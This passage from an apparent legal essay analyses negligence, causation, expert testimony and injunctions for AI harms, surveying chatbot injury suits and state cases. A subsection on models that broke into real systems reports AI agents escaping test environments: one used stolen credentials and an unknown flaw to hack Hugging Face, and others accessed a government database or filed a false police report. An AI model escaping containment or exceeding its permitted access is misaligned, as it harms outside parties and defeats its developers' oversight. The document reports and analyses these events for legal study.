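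A negligence claimant also has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, which can be harder than showing that the model caused it. In the laboratory comparison described earlier, 15 of 50 people completed a dangerous step with a model's help, compared with 5 of 50 without it. The relative risk is 3, so the model probably accounts for any given success, though with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.6. Suppose the developer's only mistake was to omit a filter that would have stopped half of the people using the model from getting help. With the filter, the success rate would have been 20 percent instead of 30. The relative risk from omitting it is therefore only 1.5, and the chance that it would have prevented a given success is 33 percent. The claimant would do better to argue that releasing the model at all was careless,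 because the relative risk of 3 would then apply.

When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the developer will also argue that the criminal is the real cause of the harm. In American law this defence often fails if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the developer's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves a master key in the lobby may be liable for a theft. Under the EU Directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the damage. The victim must still link the crime to a particular model, which is hardest when the criminal used a downloaded copy.

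### Whether a court would hear estimates of catastrophe

An expert might want to testify that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. After a catastrophe, this testimony would usually bear on whether the developer took reasonable care, since the jury would already know that the catastrophe had happened. Under Rule 702, a judge would ask what data support the number and how often the expert's method has been wrong. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among forecasters with strong track records. Disagreement alone does not make an opinion inadmissible, but nobody can check either estimate against past cases. A judge could reasonably exclude the testimony because the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, as in *Joiner*.

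Narrower testimony would be more likely to be admitted. An expert could describe an experiment on how much a model helps untrained people, the rate at which testers broke through its safeguards, or the security practices of other companies. The expert could also build an estimate from several such measurements, if each step had some support and the final range reflected the uncertainty. Even the tournament results might be admissible to show that the developer had been warned, though not that the warning was correct.

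Judges are often more willing to hear disputed expert testimony when they decide a case without a jury, since they can disregard it if it turns out to be unreliable. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction might therefore hear an estimate of catastrophic risk that would be kept from a jury in a damages trial.

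## Asking a court to stop a technology before it causes harm

Courts award damages after the harm, which is too late for a disaster that no company could pay for. An injunction could prevent the harm, but the person seeking one can offer the judge only a forecast, and American courts test that forecast more than once.

A claimant in federal court first needs standing, which requires the feared injury to be concrete and imminent. The claimant must also identify a law that the defendant is breaking or about to break. To get a preliminary injunction, the claimant must also meet the *Winter* test, which requires showing that success on the merits and irreparable harm are both likely, regardless of the balance of hardships.

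The requirement that harm be "likely" is the main difficulty. Suppose one factory will almost certainly kill a neighbour this year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. The second factory's expected death toll is 1,000, but only the first is likely to kill anyone. A judge considers the size of the harm when comparing hardships, but a claimant who fears an improbable disaster may lose before that step.

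### Standing from a statistical risk

A court accepted a small risk to each person as an injury in a case brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with nearly half a million members. NRDC challenged exemptions that let farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet light. The D.C. Circuit (2006) first dismissed the case for lack of standing, then reversed itself after both sides supplied new information. One person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the exemptions was only about 1 in 200,000, but the court inferred that two to four of NRDC's members would develop cancer. NRDC still lost, because the treaty decisions it relied on did not have the force of law in the United States, according to Wiley Rein & Fielding (2006), a law firm that represented the pesticide's makers.

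This reasoning suits harms that affect people separately. If an event instead had a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing all half a million members, the expected number of victims would also be between two and three, but almost certainly nobody would die, so a court could not infer that any member would be hurt.

Even when the harm is cancer, a group may no longer be able to sue on the ground that some of its members will probably suffer it. The D.C. Circuit (2008) dismissed Public Citizen's challenge to a rule on tyre-pressure warnings because the group had not shown both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. In Summers v. Earth Island Institute (2009), the Supreme Court refused, 5–4, to infer from the Sierra Club's 700,000 members that a challenged forestry rule would affect at least one of them. The club had to identify the member, but nobody can name in advance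 the people who will get cancer from a thinner ozone layer. In other cases, the Supreme Court has accepted a "substantial risk" of future harm without saying how large the risk must be.

### Reserve Mining gets time to stop

Reserve Mining processed iron ore on the Minnesota shore of Lake Superior and dumped the waste in the lake. Asbestos-like fibres turned up in Duluth's drinking water. In 1974 the trial judge, Miles Lord, found a serious health hazard but wrote that nobody could yet quantify it, partly because asbestos diseases take 15 to 20 years to appear (*United States v. Reserve Mining Company*). He ordered the company to stop at once. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), Lord thought Reserve could afford to dispose of the waste on land and was using its employees as hostages to protect its profits. Two days after the plant closed, an appeals court let it reopen for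 70 days on condition that the company prepared a plan to end the pollution.

The full Eighth Circuit (1975) agreed with Lord that the potential threat was grave enough to require a remedy, although it could not find that harm was more likely than not. It relied mainly on the wording of the federal water pollution statute, which covered discharges "endangering" health, a term the judges read to include potential harm. But they would not close a plant producing 12 percent of the country's iron ore over a danger that was neither "imminent" nor "certain", as Resources' *Compromise on taconite* reports. They gave the company reasonable time to move its waste disposal onshore, and it stopped dumping in the lake in 1980.

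The outcome is a sensible compromise for a danger that builds up with exposure, since a few more years of dumping added only part of the risk. It would be a worse compromise for a danger that might cause a sudden disaster during those years.

### Engineered bacteria and alfalfa

Claimants have also stopped technologies by challenging the government's environmental review. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved an outdoor test of genetically engineered bacteria that might protect potato plants from frost. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). In Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld an injunction against the test because the NIH had not adequately considered whether the bacteria would spread. The Foundation did not have to prove that the bacteria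 would cause damage. The court lifted a broader ban on approving other releases, and the researchers ran the test in 1987 after further reviews.

The Supreme Court made this strategy harder in Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms (2010). The Agriculture Department had not prepared a full environmental study before it deregulated alfalfa engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup, so a trial judge banned almost all new planting until the study was done. The Justices struck down the ban by seven votes to one. They held that a missing study does not justify an injunction unless the claimant also passes the usual four-part test, and said that cancelling the Department's decision might have been enough.

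The conventional alfalfa growers did have standing, however. Bees could carry the engineered genes into their fields, so they would have to pay for testing even if no contamination occurred. A cost that a claimant already bears because of a risk is much easier to prove than the disaster itself. But in Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to guard against a speculative danger.

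### Two attempts to stop a collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which CERN, the European physics laboratory, smashes protons together. In March 2008, before the collider started running, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii. They alleged that it might produce a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, a "strangelet" that would turn the planet into an exotic form of matter, or a magnetic monopole that would set off a runaway reaction.

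Wagner later told a television comedy programme that the odds of disaster were one in two, because it would either happen or not. The same reasoning would give any event a one in two chance, and Schneier (2009) ridiculed it in *Mathematical Illiteracy*. According to Physics World, CERN's John Ellis told the programme that no expert saw the slightest risk.

No American judge had to choose between these answers. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because NEPA applies only to major federal actions, and the American role did not qualify. The United States had paid $531 million, less than 10 percent of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), holding that a speculative fear is not an injury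 and that an order against the American government would not stop a machine that CERN controlled. Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

Tan recounts that the government had also argued that the injury was not personal to the claimant, since the collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. This was its weakest argument. If a claim failed because the injury was widely shared, nobody could challenge a danger to everybody. The Supreme Court has allowed claims over widely shared injuries if they are concrete, as death is.

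A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, started from a better legal position, because Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect life. She said that the collider could, in the worst case, destroy the planet in less than five years, and she asked the courts to make Germany, a CERN member, press for a limit on the collider's energy.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2010) accepted much of her legal theory. It applied its Kalkar test, under which such an accident must be practically out of the question. If scientists discuss a comprehensible way such an accident could happen, or cannot fully exclude one, a state that takes part in the project must withdraw from the risky conduct.

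The claimant lost because she had not given a coherent account of the danger. The court held that a claimant cannot simply demand that the state disprove a warning, or rely on a general distrust of physics, but must address the arguments against her. Some of her supporting theories had never been published or even worked out. The size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from these requirements, since otherwise anyone could block an experiment by predicting something terrible enough. In Kalkar, by contrast, everyone agreed that the reactor's radioactivity could kill, and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it.

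This approach is better than the American one because the court considers the quality of the warning before the probability of harm. But judges must still decide which warnings are coherent in a field that few of them understand.

### Judging the experts instead of the physics

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson proposed a way for courts to decide whether to stop a technology before it causes harm. His example was the Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared could create a dangerous black hole. Johnson thought the usual tools for evaluating expert testimony were useless here. Judges ask whether an expert's theory can be tested, but the only test that could confirm the critics' theory would destroy the Earth.

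Cost-benefit analysis does no better, because slightly different guesses reverse the answer. The judge and scholar Richard Posner had valued the loss from human extinction at $500 trillion after discounting, and assumed a 1 in 10 million annual chance that an earlier American collider would cause it. That made the expected loss over ten years $500 million. Together with $1.7 billion in costs, it exceeded the $2.1 billion in research benefits by $100 million. Johnson raised the guessed benefits to $3 billion, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have left out Posner's doubling of the loss to allow for future generations, but restoring it still leaves a gain of about $950 million.

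Johnson would have the judge examine the people and how they reached their conclusion, by asking four questions:

1. Is the underlying theory settled? In 1999 physicists argued that colliders were too weak to make black holes. By 2001 theorists thought the new one might make them. CERN then relied on the holes evaporating, until a respected physicist questioned that theory. Its 2008 argument depended partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars.
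2. Could the work contain mistakes? The physicist Adrian Kent found conceptual errors in both of the main safety papers on the American collider.
3. Does the group discourage doubt? Johnson points to the space shuttle *Columbia*, whose managers favoured evidence that a foam strike was harmless.
4. Do the assessors have a stake in the answer? Every author of the two main papers on black holes at CERN had a connection with the laboratory.

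The second question has some mathematics behind it, which Johnson takes from the Oxford researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's estimate holds only if the expert's argument is sound, so the full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose an expert puts the risk of disaster at 1 in 1 billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the expert's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the expert's figure.

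But the result depends on the last number, the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and a judge can't get that from Johnson's four questions. A bad proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to collapse. The questions can give a judge reason to trust an assurance less, but a judge who treated every weak assurance as evidence of danger could stop almost any new science. Johnson saw this problem and worried about frivolous objectors turning courts into "marionettes", but the proposal doesn't say how much doubt should justify an injunction.

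Physicists object that they would hardly risk their own children. Johnson answers that they might accept a higher risk than other people would. One of the papers Kent criticised had called a bound of 1 in 5,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth "a comfortable margin of error". That figure was an upper limit under pessimistic assumptions, not an estimate, but it is still startling that anyone found it comfortable. After Kent's criticism, the paper was revised to lower the bound to 1 in 50,000 and remove the opinion on what was acceptable.

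The law is another obstacle. Johnson relied on a version of the preliminary injunction test that requires only "serious questions" if the hardships tip sharply towards the claimant, but *Winter* also requires irreparable harm to be likely. Johnson's best precedent is a 1946 case in which a railway tried to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that supported a mountainside. The odds of a landslide hitting a train were low, but the Sixth Circuit ruled for the railway, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would also have prevented the railway from running trains, since doing so always carries some risk to life.

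Johnson's questions would work better as grounds for a milder order. A judge who found that everyone vouching for a project had a stake in it could require an independent review before the next stage. The physicist Francesco Calogero had suggested something similar, in which one team would assess the danger objectively and another would try to prove the experiment unsafe.

### Who could stop an AI model

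A claimant seeking to halt the training or release of a frontier model would have an advantage over Wagner. CERN denied that there was any danger, but in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many researchers have also published accounts of how a disaster might happen. A German court would find it hard to dismiss all of these accounts as incoherent, though it would probably let the government choose its own precautions. Johnson's fourth question is also more awkward for AI developers than for CERN, since many of the employees who test a model own shares in the company selling it.

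None of this makes the harm likely in the *Winter* sense. The claimant would also need a law to enforce. NEPA is a poor fit, because private companies pay for the training and the statute concerns the physical environment. A challenge to a federal policy of speeding up AI might fail for the same reasons as a recent climate case. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed young people's claims against executive orders promoting fossil fuels, because their injuries were too speculative to trace to the orders and the remedy was beyond a court's power (Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026)).

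State law is more promising because state courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, and a state attorney general can ask a court to stop a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with public health or safety) without showing a personal injury. A bank that had to strengthen its defences because criminals were already using a model against it might also have standing, like the alfalfa growers. An attorney general or a bank would find it easier to challenge a release than a training run, which endangers outsiders only if the model escapes, is stolen, or acts on outside systems during training.

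Timing matters most for a model that anyone can download, because no court can recall the copies. In 1979 a federal judge faced a similar problem when *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned an article on how hydrogen bombs work. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he blocked publication because wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. A statute authorised injunctions against revealing nuclear secrets. Six months later the government dropped the case, after a newspaper printed similar information. An order against one AI developer would likewise achieve little if a rival was about to release an equally capable model.

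Even a claimant with a strong case might struggle to afford a preliminary injunction. Federal courts ordinarily require the claimant to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. Judges can reduce the amount, but delaying a frontier model could cost its developer billions.

A narrow order avoids most of these difficulties. In April 2026, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to keep one user's account blocked. A judge can assess the danger one person poses from what that person has already done, and blocking a single account places almost no burden on the company. The same reasoning could support an order to finish a promised safety test before a release, or to keep a model on the developer's own servers until a known weakness is fixed. A legislature could extend it by letting courts act against a model that "endangers" the public.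 That word allowed the Eighth Circuit to act before anyone in Duluth could prove that the water had made them ill.

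## What courts have decided about AI harm so far

By early December 2026, no jury had returned a verdict in a case that blamed a chatbot for an injury. Judges had let some of these claims go forward, Character.AI had settled others, and ten states had sued OpenAI. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss it assumes they are true and considers whether they would amount to a valid claim. A settlement leaves the facts undecided, and a verdict decides them only for that case. Trial judges don't bind one another, so a general rule has to come from an appeals court, which few AI injury cases have reached.

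### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling came in Megan Garcia's suit over her son's suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the suit. She held that Garcia could bring product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas its chatbots expressed. A presentation at George Mason University (2026) cautiously summarised the ruling as meaning that the app "may be considered" a product.

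The distinction between a product's design and its words is easy to apply to an age check but harder with a chatbot that tells a child it loves him. Making the chatbot behave like a person was the company's design choice, but the child experiences that choice only through the chatbot's words.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, since releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. Google stayed in the case, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component.

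According to the website AI Productivity, Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, so Conway never had to return to these questions. Her ruling is still useful to claimants, but it is one trial judge's view of unproven allegations.

### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended the conversations. If true, this would help show that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It also argues that he broke its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid using the chatbot for self-harm. The terms-of-use argument is weak as a complete defence, because manufacturers must usually allow for foreseeable misuse and a popular chatbot will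 obviously attract teenagers.

Causation may be a better defence. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, though they made exceptions, such as when the defendant had caused an uncontrollable impulse. Judges will have to decide whether months of conversation with a chatbot fall under an existing exception or justify a new one.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Coordination lets one judge rule on the cases' common questions together, but it does not indicate who is right. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the claimants' team of lead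 lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter for talk of suicide would not flag those words. Plaintiffs who claim gradual influence therefore need to describe a different safer design, such as one that limits how long a chatbot develops one dark theme with a child.

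OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, not a product, in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the families will probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI can cite a 1991 case in which two people relied on an encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in the book was not a product. In 2020 the Third Circuit reached the same result for a tool that scored the risk of releasing defendants before trial, though that opinion does not bind later courts. The families can reply that OpenAI, like a manufacturer, supplies the same software to hundreds of millions of people, and that they are complaining about how the software behaves, not about a mistaken fact.

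### When a user harms somebody else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI in California state court and his sued in federal court, both alleging that ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusions. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state case. Seeborg refused in April 2026 and said that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law, according to Courthouse News. The ruling concerned only which court should proceed, not whether OpenAI was liable.

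Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that one of Seeborg's reasons was that the two estates' claims might involve different facts. He reasoned that a failure to warn depends on the specific risks the company knew about, and that the risk of self-harm may differ from the risk of harm to others. On this approach, a developer that knew its model could worsen suicidal thinking did not necessarily know that the model could encourage a killing. If later courts follow this reasoning, claimants would have to show separately what the developer knew about each danger.

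The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

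OpenAI's argument about knowledge would be harder to make in seven suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026).

American law does not normally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, but in Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. A therapist knows the patient, whereas OpenAI would have to rely largely on automated screening. If OpenAI had 500 million users and 50 of them were planning a shooting, a filter that caught 90 percent of those 50 and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the rest would flag 45 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless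 ones. If OpenAI had to report every flag, police would go to the homes of thousands of innocent people. A duty to have a person review the most serious flags, and to report those that still look credible, is much easier to defend.

### Two rulings on chatbot mistakes, and a Tesla verdict

Courts have ruled on reasonable care in a few chatbot disputes that did not involve physical injury. When a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit in 2023, it produced a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost without a trial in May 2025. The judge gave several reasons, including that the journalist had not believed the claim and that Walters had suffered no damage. She also found no evidence of negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. She rejected Walters's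 argument that a prudent company would not release a system that invents falsehoods about people, because that standard would make OpenAI liable however careful it was.

That reasoning fits a mistake that did little harm and that the journalist soon caught. It would be less convincing for a model that helped someone make a weapon, because a general warning to the user does not protect the victims, and the possible harm might be large enough to make the release itself unreasonable.

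In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for wrong advice its website chatbot gave a grieving passenger about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision sets no precedent and the award was only a few hundred dollars, but companies that let AI agents make commitments to customers can expect the case to be cited.

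A far larger award came in a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. The claimants argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

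In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensation at $129 million and held Tesla 33 percent responsible, making its share about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, leaving Tesla to appeal to the Eleventh Circuit. The jurors held McGee, the driver, mostly responsible but still made Tesla pay because they thought a safer design should have allowed for a driver's carelessness. AI developers will often blame a user too, and this verdict suggests that the argument may reduce their share of the damages without defeating the claim. The comparison is weaker when the user intends to cause harm.

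### The social media trials

The closest completed trials about software harming young people's mental health involve social media. In Los Angeles, a twenty-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine said that the apps had addicted her and damaged her mental health. In March 2026 a jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube negligent. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta had to pay 70 percent of each sum and YouTube the rest.

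Before the Los Angeles trial, the judge ruled that the apps were not products under strict product liability law, but she let the negligence claims continue. A federal judge handling similar cases assessed the apps feature by feature and let some product claims go ahead. The Los Angeles verdict shows that claimants can win without settling whether software is a product, though they must persuade a jury that the company was careless.

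On causation, the companies pointed to other difficulties in the woman's life. Under California law, she had to show only that their negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, which means more than a trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. That test will help the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco, although they too must answer the argument that the same harm would have happened anyway.

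Social media companies also rely on Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. To avoid it, the woman's lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling rather than on other users' posts. OpenAI has raised Section 230 in the Raine case, but the defence fits a chatbot poorly because OpenAI's own model writes the answers. Arguing that the answers come from someone else is also hard to reconcile with claiming them as OpenAI's own speech. OpenAI could avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character.AI did.

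A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. Because the penalty depended on the number of violations, New Mexico did not have to prove that Instagram had harmed a particular child. A public nuisance claim went to the judge separately.

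Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026 and agreed to terms on how it designs its services, but no court decided whether the old designs were unlawful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) suggests that the settlement may have encouraged the states to take on more technology companies.

### Models that broke into real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the environment from the outside world. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

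OpenAI has admitted that much. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives further details, which no court has tested. It describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that agents were getting out, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

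CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed unsanctioned actions by their systems during cybersecurity tests. In a September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic said it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

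Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by several advocacy groups, lists more incidents, including access to an Australian government healthcare database, an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

The incidents make it harder for a developer to claim that it could not have foreseen an agent breaking out. A jury should judge OpenAI's July test by what the company knew at the time, which is why California stresses the earlier warning signs. But any developer that has run such a test since July 21 did so knowing that agents can break out of an environment their developer believed was secure. Courts also generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not its full extent. If an escaped agent broke into a hospital's network and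 patients died, the developer could not avoid liability just because earlier break-ins had done little damage.

The figure of 80 is harder to interpret because it depends on the number of tests: 80 failures in 1,000 would suggest recklessness, but 80 in ten million might be compatible with good controls. The alleged delay in noticing the Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence of carelessness, because monitoring is an obvious precaution whatever the failure rate. The safeguards OpenAI has added since then will be less useful to claimants, because American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof that earlier conduct was negligent. The rule exists so that companies do not hesitate to fix a danger.

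### States sue over products and testing

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General called the company's practices a public nuisance and asked the court to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On October 14, eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their complaints share lawyers and much of their wording, but each state filed in its own courts, so judges in nine states may reach different answers on nearly the same claims.

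According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also accuse it of designing models that flatter users and imitate human emotion to keep them engaged, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the claims about misleading statements don't require the states to prove what caused each user's injury. But these claims are limited as a way to control risk, because a developer that described its products' dangers accurately would have a good defense against them, however large the dangers were.

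Iowa's suit goes further, with a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In August, Iowa and 14 other states had written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, complaining that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was secure and isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Most of the other claims concern something OpenAI told or supplied to the public, but Hugging Face could be harmed without using ChatGPT. If the court accepts the count, developers could be liable for what they do before a model goes on sale, which is where product liability law is weakest. Iowa will have to show that its law applies to a company's internal experiment outside the state.

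California sued OpenAI over the same attack on November 16. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from the allegedly risky practices. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. As in the tug case about radios, a shared problem does not excuse a company if the whole industry has been too slow to take precautions. But the fact that other labs have the same problem could help OpenAI show that no better containment method was available.

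California's nuisance claim has a useful precedent in a 2017 decision by a California appeals court, which held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Courts elsewhere have been less receptive. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. OpenAI can also argue that a nuisance is a continuing condition and that the company has since fixed the faults behind one attack. California has anticipated this argument by alleging that similar attacks followed.

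Days earlier, the advocacy groups filed their case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* (Ordonez and Zahn, 2026) had reported another nonprofit's suit against OpenAI in September. The groups cite the developers' own forecasts against them, including a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Under California's unfair competition law, private claimants must have lost money or property, but the state's highest court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting resources to counter the practice it is challenging. The groups are therefore better placed than they would be in federal court, though they must still show that the developers' conduct is unlawful, unfair or deceptive.

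*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) quotes an interview in which Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, answered, "we refuse to accept that." Negligence law permits some harm, but only after reasonable precautions, so neither position describes the law.

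### Decided and open questions

| Question | What courts have decided, and at what level | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to users | A federal trial judge found in Garcia that the claimant had adequately alleged a duty | Whether appeals courts agree, and whether the duty covers purely emotional harm |
| Duty to a user's victims | No ruling on the merits in the Soelberg, Florida State or Tumbler Ridge cases | Whether a developer must report a dangerous user, and how much it must know first |
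| Product status | A federal trial judge let claims about an app's design proceed in Garcia; a California trial judge rejected strict product liability for social media apps | Whether ChatGPT is a product, and where design ends and ideas begin |
| Speech | The Garcia judge declined to treat chatbot output as speech at an early stage | Whether the First Amendment protects the output, and for whose benefit |
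| Section 230 | Trial judges let some claims about social media design proceed | Whether the statute protects text that a company's own model writes |
| Causation | Juries found it in the Los Angeles social media case and the Tesla case | Whether a chatbot can be a legal cause of suicide or of a user's crime |
| Reasonable design and care | A Georgia trial judge found no negligence in the Walters defamation case; a federal jury found Tesla's design defective | What safeguards a frontier developer must use to prevent physical harm |
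| Testing of agents | No ruling on the merits | Whether a state can hold a developer liable for an escape during testing, without a sale or release |

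## Estimating the risk that lawsuits would let AI developers run

No court has said how much catastrophic risk a frontier developer may run. The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to reduce the risk they run, but only up to a point. In practice, the law tolerates whatever risk they can run without a court stopping them or making them pay enough to change course. Estimating that level roughly requires three numbers: the cost of a safeguard, the most the developer could pay after a disaster, and the chance that it would have to pay.

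### From the cost of a safeguard to a tolerated risk

Imagine a developer that cares about nothing except liability. A safeguard costs B a year and makes a disaster less likely. If the disaster happens, the developer will pay at most K. On average the safeguard saves it K multiplied by the reduction in risk, so it skips the safeguard when

reduction in annual risk < B / K

The $50 million safeguard discussed earlier cuts the annual chance of a $100 billion harm from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, or by 0.1 percentage points. If the developer can pay no more than $20 billion, that reduction saves it only $20 million a year on average, so it leaves the safeguard out. It would gain from a $50 million safeguard only if the annual risk fell by more than 0.25 points. The Hand formula counts the full $100 billion, so it requires any $50 million safeguard that lowers the annual risk by more than 0.05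 points. A jury could therefore find the developer negligent for a decision that saved it money on average.

The calculation so far assumes that the developer will certainly pay. If the chance that it pays is only q, the threshold rises to B / (q × K).

| Most the developer could pay | Chance that it pays | Smallest cut in annual risk worth $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (the full harm) | 100% | 0.05 percentage points |
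| $20 billion | 100% | 0.25 |
| $20 billion | 50% | 0.5 |
| $20 billion | 25% | 1 |
| $20 billion | 10% | 2.5 |
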